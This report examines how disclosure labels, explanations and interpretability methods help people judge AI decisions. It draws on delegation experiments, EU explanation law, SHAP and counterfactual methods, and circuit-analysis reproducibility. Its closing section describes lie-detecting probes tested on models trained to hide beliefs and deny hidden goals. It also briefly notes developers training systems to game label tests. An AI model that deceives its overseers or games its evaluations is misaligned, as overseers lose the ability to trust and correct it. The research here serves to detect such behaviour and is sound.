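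How much a high accuracy label is worth depends on how common bad systems are. If six of the ten are bad, all four good systems have the label and so do two bad ones, so a labelled system is good with probability 4/6, or two thirds. If nine are bad, one good system and three bad ones have the label, and the probability falls to one quarter. In general, if a share λ of the systems is bad, Bayes' rule gives

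P(good | high label) = (1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λ/3).

Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% of the decisions right on their own. The next table shows how often a system would be right if a participant used the available information and otherwise picked at random.

| Bad systems | Information shown | Chance that the chosen system is good | Chance that it is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
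| 30% | Names only | 70% | 67.5% | Delegate |
| 30% | Accuracy | 87.5% | 80.6% | Delegate |
| 60% | Names only | 40% | 45% | Decide alone |
| 60% | Accuracy | 66.7% | 65% | Delegate |
| 90% | Names only | 10% | 22.5% | Decide alone |
| 90% | Accuracy | 25% | 33.8% | Decide alone |
| 90% | Accuracy and data quality | 100% | 90% | Delegate |

Partial disclosure should therefore matter most when 60% of systems are bad, because it makes delegating worthwhile. When 90% are bad, it should not change the decision. The paper's expected payoffs differ slightly from these figures in some conditions but lead to the same choices.

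### What participants did with the labels

Accuracy labels did not noticeably change how often participants delegated. Whether they saw accuracy labels or only names, they delegated about 60% of decisions when 30% of systems were bad, 48% when 60% were bad, and 33% when 90% were bad. Delegation fell as bad systems became more common, but by much too little, since someone maximising their earnings would have delegated every decision in the first case and none in the last.

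Participants without labels could have learned over 30 rounds how common bad systems were, but their estimates hardly improved. They overestimated how common bad systems were when few were bad and underestimated it when many were.

The labels did help people choose better systems when they delegated, which raised their scores. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of ten, compared with people who saw only names and faced 30% bad systems. The figures are adjusted for differences between participants, such as their attitude to risk.

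| Bad systems | Names only | Accuracy | Accuracy and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 (baseline) | +1.2 | Not tested |
| 60% | −1.3 | −0.5 | Not tested |
| 90% | −1.9 | −1.7 | +1.2 |

The improvement at 90% was too small to distinguish from chance. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the labels were strong enough to offset a doubling in the share of bad systems, from 30% to 60%. This slightly overstates the result, since the labels recovered only nearly two thirds of the loss.

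They also conclude that people got worse at using the labels as bad systems became more common, with the share of bad choices 15 percentage points "too high" when 60% of systems were bad and 55 points too high at 90%. The baseline seems to be the share of all ten systems that were bad but had a high label, which was 20% and 30%. It can't be the Bayes calculation, which gives 75% in the worst market, because adding 55 points would exceed 100%. If so, participants made bad choices about 35% and 85% of the time, against 33% and 75% for someone picking at random among the systems with a high label. That would mean they used the labels about as well as possible when 60% of systems were bad, and that most of the failure at 90% came from the labels themselves.

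The most surprising result was that people with full information delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than the 810 they could have expected from delegating everything. Their earnings imply that they got only about half of their own decisions right. The researchers recruited just 30 people for this condition because theory predicted exactly what they would do, so the 58% is a rough estimate.

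Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI could each explain this, but the experiment did not test which. People with accuracy labels and few bad systems scored about as well as people with full information and many bad systems, so a regulator may help users as much by removing bad products from a market as by ensuring that every product is described completely.

### How sellers might react

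The experiment isolates the behaviour of buyers, so it cannot show what disclosure would do to a market. The price never changed and no seller could leave, so the collapse that Akerlof described could not have happened. The labels were also free and had a known error rate.

Real sellers would react to labels. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which restaurants improved their hygiene after their inspection grades became prominent. But public report cards on healthcare providers gave them a reason to avoid patients who would make their results look bad. An AI developer could similarly train a system to do well on the test that determines its label. If two thirds of bad systems earned the high label instead of one third, a labelled system in the middle market would have only an even chance of being good. Such a system would be right 52.5% of the time, and participants would do slightly better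 on their own.

The bad systems were also unrealistically inaccurate. They got only 15% of decisions right, whereas a coin toss would get half, so choosing the wrong system reduced accuracy more than it would with most poor products. The payments were only £0.10, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would behave when more is at stake. With a real diagnosis or loan, they might examine the labels more carefully, or they might delegate to avoid blame.

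### Explanations and over-reliance

An accuracy label describes a system as a whole, so it doesn't help people spot which answers are wrong, but an explanation of each answer might. The risk is over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision to AI.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this risk. In the study, 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was right on roughly 70% of these cases. Some also got a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the model more often, both when it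 was right and when it was wrong, and did not measurably change people's accuracy. The researchers had expected the most persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but the main analysis did not show this.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants could follow but would struggle to solve. They gave 125 high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a hard Indian entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also each saw a different kind of explanation. One kind was the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

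| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full chain of thought accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones, a gap of 21 points. The gap was also 21 points for people who saw arguments for and against the answer, but only 6 points for those who saw no explanation. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Compared with no explanation, the full chain of thought didn't change how often people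 accepted wrong answers, while the two-sided arguments reduced it. That would make the two-sided arguments better wherever accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference in how often they accepted them could easily be chance.

Asking users whether an explanation is useful is a poor way to test it. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. They also rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model wrote it after the answer was given.

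### When explanations do help

Explanations worked much better in an experiment with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and avoided 27.5% of its errors. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Even with explanations, participants did not avoid most of the AI's errors.

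The difference is probably due to whether people can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text, which isn't possible for a prediction that a student will fail a course. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites supporting research in which explanations reduced blind acceptance only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Showing sources may help for the same reason. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

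People can score better overall without catching more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the share of decisions in which people rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI rose from 61.8% to 63.9% when they saw explanations, and to 66.9% when they also saw separate advice based on each type of input. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so always following it would have scored 75%. Overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. In such a setting, anything that makes people more trusting will tend to raise their scores. A regulator assessing an explanation tool should therefore ask separately how often users accepted correct outputs and how often they caught wrong ones.

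### Auditors and regulators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public, and few experiments have tested whether explanations help auditors, examiners or regulators catch wrong outputs. Research on these groups is mostly interviews and opinions. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed staff at three banks and two supervisory authorities in the Netherlands and found that the banks and supervisors disagreed about how much of an AI system banks should be able to explain. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) is also an exploratory study of financial professionals' experiences.

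*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) is closer to audit work. It presents a tool that flags unusual transactions for a bank's internal auditors and shows which features of each transaction contributed most to the flag. Experts who evaluated the tool reported more confidence in their decisions and better documentation. This is weak evidence that auditors would make fewer mistakes with the tool, because explanations often raise confidence in wrong answers.

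Erlei and colleagues cite two medical studies of experts. In one, endoscopists combined AI advice sensibly with their own judgement. In the other, radiologists made better decisions when the AI was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain. Regulators may be better than the public at spotting a bad explanation, since they have training and can demand more evidence. But they also deal with companies that have a reason to make explanations persuasive, which participants in these experiments did not. To test regulators directly, researchers could give examiners automated decisions with known errors, show explanations to a random half of the examiners, and count both the errors they found and the correct decisions they challenged.

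## Tests of explanations for individual decisions

An explanation can only help people judge a decision if it is accurate. European law now entitles many people to an explanation when a bank or an employer turns them down. But the bank or employer writes the explanation and may prefer some accounts of its decision to others, and the standard methods can produce several different explanations of the same refusal.

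### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the law's non-binding preamble.

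The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

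The court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation". The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and to contest the result. It cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. Sending her the formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow it. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome.

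Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The Court of Justice ruled out such blanket exclusions. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Regulators and judges can therefore see information that the applicant cannot, although they may need help understanding it. The Vienna court that referred the case had to appoint an expert to work out what the company should disclose.

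That expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's, so that the woman could check its explanation. The Court of Justice did not include such a list in what she could demand, so her right to a true explanation does not necessarily include the means to check it.

### Decisions that involve a person

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee merely rubber-stamps it. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

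The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lets people demand an explanation of some decisions made using AI. The current text of *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation took "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if an employee made the final choice. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and in access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

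Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes this to mean that Article 86 is excluded whenever the GDPR's right applies (position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that it is also excluded in credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to an explanation of any automated assessment. Article 86 may therefore matter more to rejected job applicants than to rejected borrowers.

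Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date that European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives for the law. An amending regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed most of the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 before then.

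The amended law also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Under this wording, a private employer could keep using an old screening tool indefinitely without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

### Feature attribution and Shapley values

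A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from a formula in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant 50 with no information about her, 60 with only her income, 40 with only her debt, and 45 with both. The effect of each fact depends on which one is added first, so the method averages each fact's effect over the possible orders.

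| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 to 60: +10 | 60 to 45: −15 |
| Debt first | 40 to 45: +5 | 50 to 40: −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +7.5 | −12.5 |

The two values add up to −5, which is exactly the difference between the starting score of 50 and the final score of 45. In general, the Shapley value of input i is the average of

v(S and i) − v(S)

over all possible orders, where S is the set of inputs that come before i and v is the score the model gives when it knows only those inputs. Two inputs have two possible orders, but 20 inputs have more than two quintillion, so software relies on shortcuts or samples.

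In this example, income adds 10 points if the model's input omits the debt and 5 if it includes it, so income never has an effect equal to its +7.5 share. When the input includes both facts, the score is 5 points lower than their separate effects would suggest, and the formula splits those 5 points equally between them. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but it comes from the formula, not the model.

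A real model also cannot usually compute a score from income alone, because it needs a value for debt. SHAP fills in the missing values from a reference group of other people and averages the results, so its explanation depends on who is in the group. Suppose a second lender computes its score as income − 2 × debt, both in thousands of euros. An applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €10,000 scores 20. The table compares her with two possible reference groups.

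| Reference group | Average income | Average debt | Average score | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 10 | 30 | −10 | 0 |
| Applicants of her age | 40 | 5 | 30 | 0 | −10 |

A loan applicant's score is 10 points below the average for all applicants and also 10 points below the average for people her age. Her income accounts for the whole difference in the first comparison, and her debt does in the second. Both calculations are correct, so a lender that would rather talk about debt than income can choose the second group.

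### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have altered the decision, such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned €10,000 more". Methods usually search for the smallest such change. If the second lender approves scores of 30 or more, the applicant above could have succeeded by earning €10,000 more or by owing €5,000 less. The change in debt is smaller in euros, but a method that adjusts for how much incomes and debts vary among applicants will select the change in income if incomes vary far more than debts. Some methods are restricted to changes that a person can make. Górski contrasts telling an applicant that she should be 50 or younger with telling her to cancel her credit cards. The advice about the cards is more useful to someone who wants to apply again, while the statement about age is more useful to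 someone who suspects discrimination.

### Disagreement between methods

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a model on a standard dataset about people's incomes and used four attribution methods to explain its prediction for one person. Two were versions of SHAP. Another was LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour near the case in question, and the last derived its attributions from counterfactuals. The results differed markedly. One version of SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to the first of the 12 inputs, while the counterfactual method gave the largest share to the ninth.

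Even a single method can produce many explanations for the same decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. A lender could truthfully give a rejected applicant any of them.

Explanations also depend on details of the model that hardly affect its decisions. The researchers trained two kinds of model on a diabetes dataset, and the two agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even when both models made the same prediction for a patient, SHAP could explain it differently for each. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another, even though both had made the same decision about the person.

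In one test, researchers trained a classifier on breast-cancer data, then trained it again with the diagnoses replaced by random ones. The version trained on the real diagnoses was 96% accurate and the other had learned nothing useful, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. An explanation can therefore look sensible even when a simple accuracy test would show that the model is worthless.

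These tests show that large disagreements happen, but they don't measure how often. They used small public datasets, and Bordt and colleagues note that for some people the methods gave very similar explanations. Two methods can also disagree and both be right, because SHAP compares a person with a reference group, while a counterfactual method looks for a way to reverse the decision. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things, but they are concerned about who gets to choose between them.

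### When the provider has an interest in the outcome

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations. An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation and can try several methods to find it. A bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to prefer one that gives her little to challenge.

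The legal purpose of an explanation is to let people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and an explanation serves these purposes only if it is true. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model is a mathematical function with hundreds of inputs, with no single true reason for a decision. Any short list of the "most important" inputs depends on how importance is measured. The bank chooses the method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself, and it can defend each choice as normal practice. If the applicant objects that a different method would have attributed the decision to her postcode, she cannot show that the other method is correct.

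The bank can do this without cheating, although researchers have shown that a developer can build a model to mislead explanation tools.

In their view, having an expert examine the explanation would not solve the problem. To check whether the explanation has anything to do with the model, the expert would have to submit test cases and see what the model decides. But an expert who can do that can look for discrimination directly, without the explanation. Access to the source code and training data would show whether the bank had used its method properly, but not which of several proper methods was right.

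The argument is strongest against feature attributions. A counterfactual is a claim about the model that anyone who can query the model can test. If a bank says that an applicant would have succeeded with €10,000 more income, an examiner can enter the higher figure and check the result. But the bank can still choose which counterfactuals to give, and if 100 are true, it can leave out every one that mentions postcode. The Court of Justice has suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result, but this would allow the same selectivity unless the person can choose which changes to ask about.

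The claim that explanations become redundant also applies only to examiners with access to the model. The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case had no access, and even the poor information she received helped her, because it conflicted with the refusal and gave her grounds to complain. Bordt and colleagues are right that an explanation from an interested party cannot establish that a decision was fair, but it can show that a company has contradicted itself.

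### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on after-the-fact explanations of black-box models. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and nobody can be sure which. She recommends models simple enough to read directly, such as short scoring systems and lists of rules. She disputes that such models are usually less accurate when the data consist of well-defined facts such as age, income and past defaults.

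Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, gives evidence for her view. The usual high-accuracy models for such data consist of hundreds of boosted trees. A single variable might appear in 30 trees with 15 different cut-off points, so a doctor who wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient would have to piece the reason together from all 30 trees. Krishnamoorthy's method allows each variable to appear in only one tree, then sets all the weights in one step and removes the rules that contribute little. Each prediction is a sum of separate, named contributions that a reviewer can read off the model.

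On 12 medical datasets, this model's accuracy was competitive with that of the opaque ones. To examine all of XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, a reviewer would have to read 9 to 87 times as many conditions. The study counted conditions but did not test whether doctors understood them. Even models classed as interpretable can be very long. In this study, one established type needed more than 12,000 conditions for a breast-cancer dataset with only 30 variables.

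A linear model with all 518 variables also performed nearly as well as the complex one on Blattner and colleagues' credit data. A company should therefore have to show that it needs an opaque model for decisions based on tables of financial or medical facts. Rudin's case is much harder to make for a language model that reads job applications, because free text has no short list of meaningful inputs.

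A readable model also removes most of the provider's freedom to choose an explanation, since everyone can read the same rules. Bordt and colleagues expected much of their criticism not to apply to such models, but knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings. The lender still decides which variables to include, and a readable rule can contain a substitute for postcode.

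### Fixed methods and settings

A regulator could allow opaque models but require every lender to explain decisions using the same attribution method, with the same settings, and to compare each applicant with the same reference group. The lender in the earlier example could then no longer choose whether to blame income or debt. Explanations would also be easier to compare across lenders and from year to year.

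Researchers have made some progress on suitable standards. Bordt and colleagues cite work on principled ways to choose LIME's main setting, and tests that rule out methods whose explanations do not respond to changes in the model. But many defensible methods pass such tests, so the regulator would have to decide which question an explanation should answer. For example, comparing an applicant with everyone who applied may suit a dispute about affordability, while comparing her with similar people may suit one about unequal treatment.

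Standardisation would also leave the lender free to choose the model. As the diabetes test showed, two models that nearly always agree can have different explanations under the same method and settings. A lender could train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations. A regulator could ask for a record of the models the lender rejected, but it would have to trust that the record was complete or find a way to check.

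### Justifying the decision

Górski would require lenders to justify credit refusals with reasons that a court could assess. He thinks an account of the model doesn't give applicants what they need. If a lender tells an applicant that her age of 55 contributed 40% to her rejection, she learns something about the calculation, but not whether the lender was entitled to count her age or why a person of 55 should be a worse risk.

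The idea draws on a distinction in philosophy between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. When a higher court reviews a ruling, it considers whether the facts and the law support the judge's stated reasons, not what caused the judge to reach the ruling. In credit scoring, the Consumer Credit Directive supplies a standard by requiring lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. A lender might say that an applicant's income, after rent and existing repayments, would not cover the new loan. The applicant could then challenge the figures or argue that the rule is unreasonable, without needing access to the model.

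The lender's stated reasons may have had nothing to do with the refusal. A model might reject someone because of her postcode, and the lender could then search her file for a respectable reason. A judge can do this too, but a company that handles thousands of applications can automate it. The Court of Justice requires a description of the procedure "actually applied", which seems to rule out giving only a justification. Górski's proposal is compatible with that requirement because he wants the right to an explanation to include both a legal justification and a technical account.

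An accurate technical account is also inadequate if the person can't act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about feature attributions, citing the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale. An applicant contesting a lender's refusal needs to know which facts the lender relied on and which rule it applied, so that she can correct any factual errors or dispute the rule.

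### From one decision to the whole system

A regulator can learn from a single explanation that a system does something, but not that it never does it. Suppose an examiner confirms that a lender would have approved a 55-year-old applicant if she had been 45 and otherwise identical. That proves the system's decisions can depend on age. If the change in age had made no difference, the examiner would have learned only about that applicant. The system might consider age only for people with low incomes, and even an accurate explanation of its decision about someone with a high income would not show this.

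Explanations that arrive through complaints are also an unrepresentative sample, because people who were approved rarely ask why and many who were refused never complain. Complaints are more useful for helping a regulator decide where to investigate. BEUC wants official guidelines to set out a procedure in which people first request an explanation under Article 86 and then report any sign of a violation to the authority that supervises AI systems.

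To find out how common a problem is, the regulator has to choose the cases itself. Suppose it draws 300 refusals at random from a lender's records and resubmits each one with a different postcode. If none of the decisions changes, the regulator can be 95% confident that changing the postcode in the same way would reverse no more than about 1% of the lender's refusals. It could not draw that conclusion from 300 explanations the lender had picked, even if they were all true.

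Bordt and colleagues recommend direct tests of this kind, including comparisons of how a system treats different groups, using data the examiner has chosen. The GDPR already gives data-protection authorities the power to obtain from a company all the information they need for their work. An authority with the staff to use that power has little reason to judge a lender's system by the explanations the lender sends its customers.

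## Tests of explanations drawn from a model's internals

Attribution and counterfactual methods explain a decision by changing a model's inputs and comparing its outputs. Interpretability researchers instead study the computation between input and output. Their methods might show, for example, whether a chatbot's answer contradicts what its internal activity indicates is true. But a regulator can rely on such a finding only if a second analyst studying the same model would reach a compatible one. Few outsiders have the access needed to check this.

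### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A language model represents each word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer of the network. Anyone with white-box access can record these lists, but working out what they mean is hard.

A probe is a simple classifier, and the easiest tool for detecting a property such as dishonesty in a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanied dishonesty in the training examples, such as the wording of an instruction to lie.

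To train a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts that nobody has named. It rests on the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in each list, by giving each concept its own direction, or pattern across the whole list. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

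x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Here each d is a direction, and training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping nearly every z at zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a direction most strongly and labels that direction with a hypothesis about what it represents, such as "legal terms".

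Circuit discovery tries to identify the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. Researchers remove connections between the network's components, usually by replacing the values that pass along a connection with an average or with values from another text. The connections whose removal changes the behaviour most form the circuit. Removing connections can support a claim about what causes the behaviour, which a probe alone cannot do.

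Two legitimate tests can identify different components as responsible for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of a behaviour that needs several components in a chain. Damaging any one of them in a working network stops the behaviour, so that test identifies them all. Repairing one at a time in a damaged network restores the behaviour only when the repaired component is the last in the chain, so that test identifies only the last one.

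### A test of whether analysts agree

*Explanation Multiplicity*, which Ajay Mahale published in August 2026, measures how much such choices could affect a document filed with a regulator. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system" and the measures that help people interpret its outputs. A provider could base part of this documentation on a circuit. The study tests whether two competent analysts using the same model and software, but different defensible settings, would file the same statement.

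The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The study counted 156 components in the network and 32,491 connections between them.

Mahale varied seven settings:

- the rule for scoring how important each connection is
- the method of removing connections
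- the altered text that supplies replacement values
- the measure of performance
- the cutoff that determines the size of the circuit
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation, and the analysis plan was public before the main experiment began. The plan covered 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring rules crashed because of a fault in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cutoff, so the other 7,561 produced a claim.

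A fixed program converted each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file. Each statement gave the circuit's main location in the network (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible statements appeared in the results.

| Statement about the same behaviour | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
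| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| The other six statements | 21.7% |

The flip rate is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements. With this many analyses, it is almost exactly 1 minus the sum of the statements' squared shares, or 73.2%. It would have been 88.9% if all nine statements had been equally common. The two most common statements contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late ones.

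The circuits themselves also had little in common. In the median pair, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit appeared in both.

Standardising one setting would not solve the problem. The performance measure was the most influential choice, but if every analyst used the same one, the flip rate would still be 59.4%. If they all used the same removal method instead, it would be 70.1%. The random sample of prompts made almost no difference. *CircuitKIT* (2026) is one of the toolkits that make these methods easier for outsiders to run, but it had not fully measured how stable its results are across random seeds. On this evidence, testing more seeds would reveal only a small part of the disagreement.

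### How circuit size affects the result

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. The flip rate was 27.5% between circuits of equal size, and 27.1% when the statement also left out size. The rate for random circuits of equal size was 42.3%, so the discovered circuits carry information about the model.

The 27% flip rate averages two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always produced the same statement, while smaller circuits had flip rates from 34% to 58%, depending on their size. Without the two largest sizes, the overall rate for circuits of equal size rises to about 45%. The largest circuits probably produce the same statement because they include so much of the network. A circuit with 10,000 connections contains nearly a third of it and touches almost every component, so the program is almost certain to call it "distributed".

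On the other hand, 73.2% may overstate how often careful analysts would disagree, because an analyst who checked that a circuit could do the task before filing it would have rejected many of the smallest ones. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size got about 51% of the examples right, which is hardly better than guessing if the test was a choice between two names. But the circuits that did the task best were also the largest, and a circuit that includes a third of the network doesn't explain much.

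The main objection to the study is that different circuits can carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found, in which case the analysts would disagree only about how to describe it. Mahale tested this by checking whether two circuits got the same examples right. The circuits agreed on 60% of examples, about what chance would produce given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. It stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, so the circuits do not seem to be interchangeable.

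The results cover one small model and one task, and nobody knows whether larger models would give more or less consistent statements. Mahale planned a repeat on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared. Outsiders can check the results because the model and code are public and the final analysis runs on an ordinary computer.

### A standard for evidence worth filing

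The study also proposes a test of whether an explanation is fit to file. The provider lists every setting a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs every combination of settings. The most common statement is fit to file if it results from at least a 1 − α share of the runs, where α is the share of disagreement the regulator will tolerate.

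At a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement must have a share of 80%, but the most common one about GPT-2 had 41.1%. Even the simplest statement for a person affected by a decision, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

This test is attractive because a regulator need not decide which settings are correct. But the provider chooses the list of settings and could leave out those that produce unfavorable answers, much as a lender can choose a convenient attribution method. A regulator would therefore need the power to add settings. Even then, analyses that share a faulty assumption can agree and still be wrong.

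The AI Act does not require descriptions of circuits, and a regulator would learn very little from knowing that a behaviour is located in the "early layers", even if every analyst agreed. The same test could apply to more useful claims, such as that a credit model does not use postcode.

### Probes that detect lies

Probes address a narrower question than circuits do, but one of their best results appears to depend on a mistake in the code. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-ran this work at the UK's AI Security Institute for their paper *Did you lie?*. They could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in how the released code set the alarm threshold. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive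 replies. They could find the mistake only because Apollo had published its code.

To test a lie detector, researchers have to know what the model believes. This is fairly easy when they instruct a model to lie about a fact it has already answered correctly. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to conceal something, for instance to assume that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. They kept only the cases where the chain of thought revealed the concealed belief. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so guessing would score 50%.

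| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 85% | 52% |
| A new probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

Another language model that read the chain of thought scored 82% on the trained models, though the way the researchers selected the cases gave it an advantage.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS* with more data and larger probes. They trained on 152,980 conversations and let some probes read several layers and many words at once. They then tested the probes on eight models that had a hidden goal and denied it, seven of them from the UK institute. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five models,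 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last. The UK institute's probes had reached about 75% on its own models. The comparison is not exact, because Hollinsworth's team kept only cases where the chain of thought matched the label, which may have removed some hard ones.

The probes also detected false answers that Chinese open-weight models gave about politically sensitive subjects, with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model.

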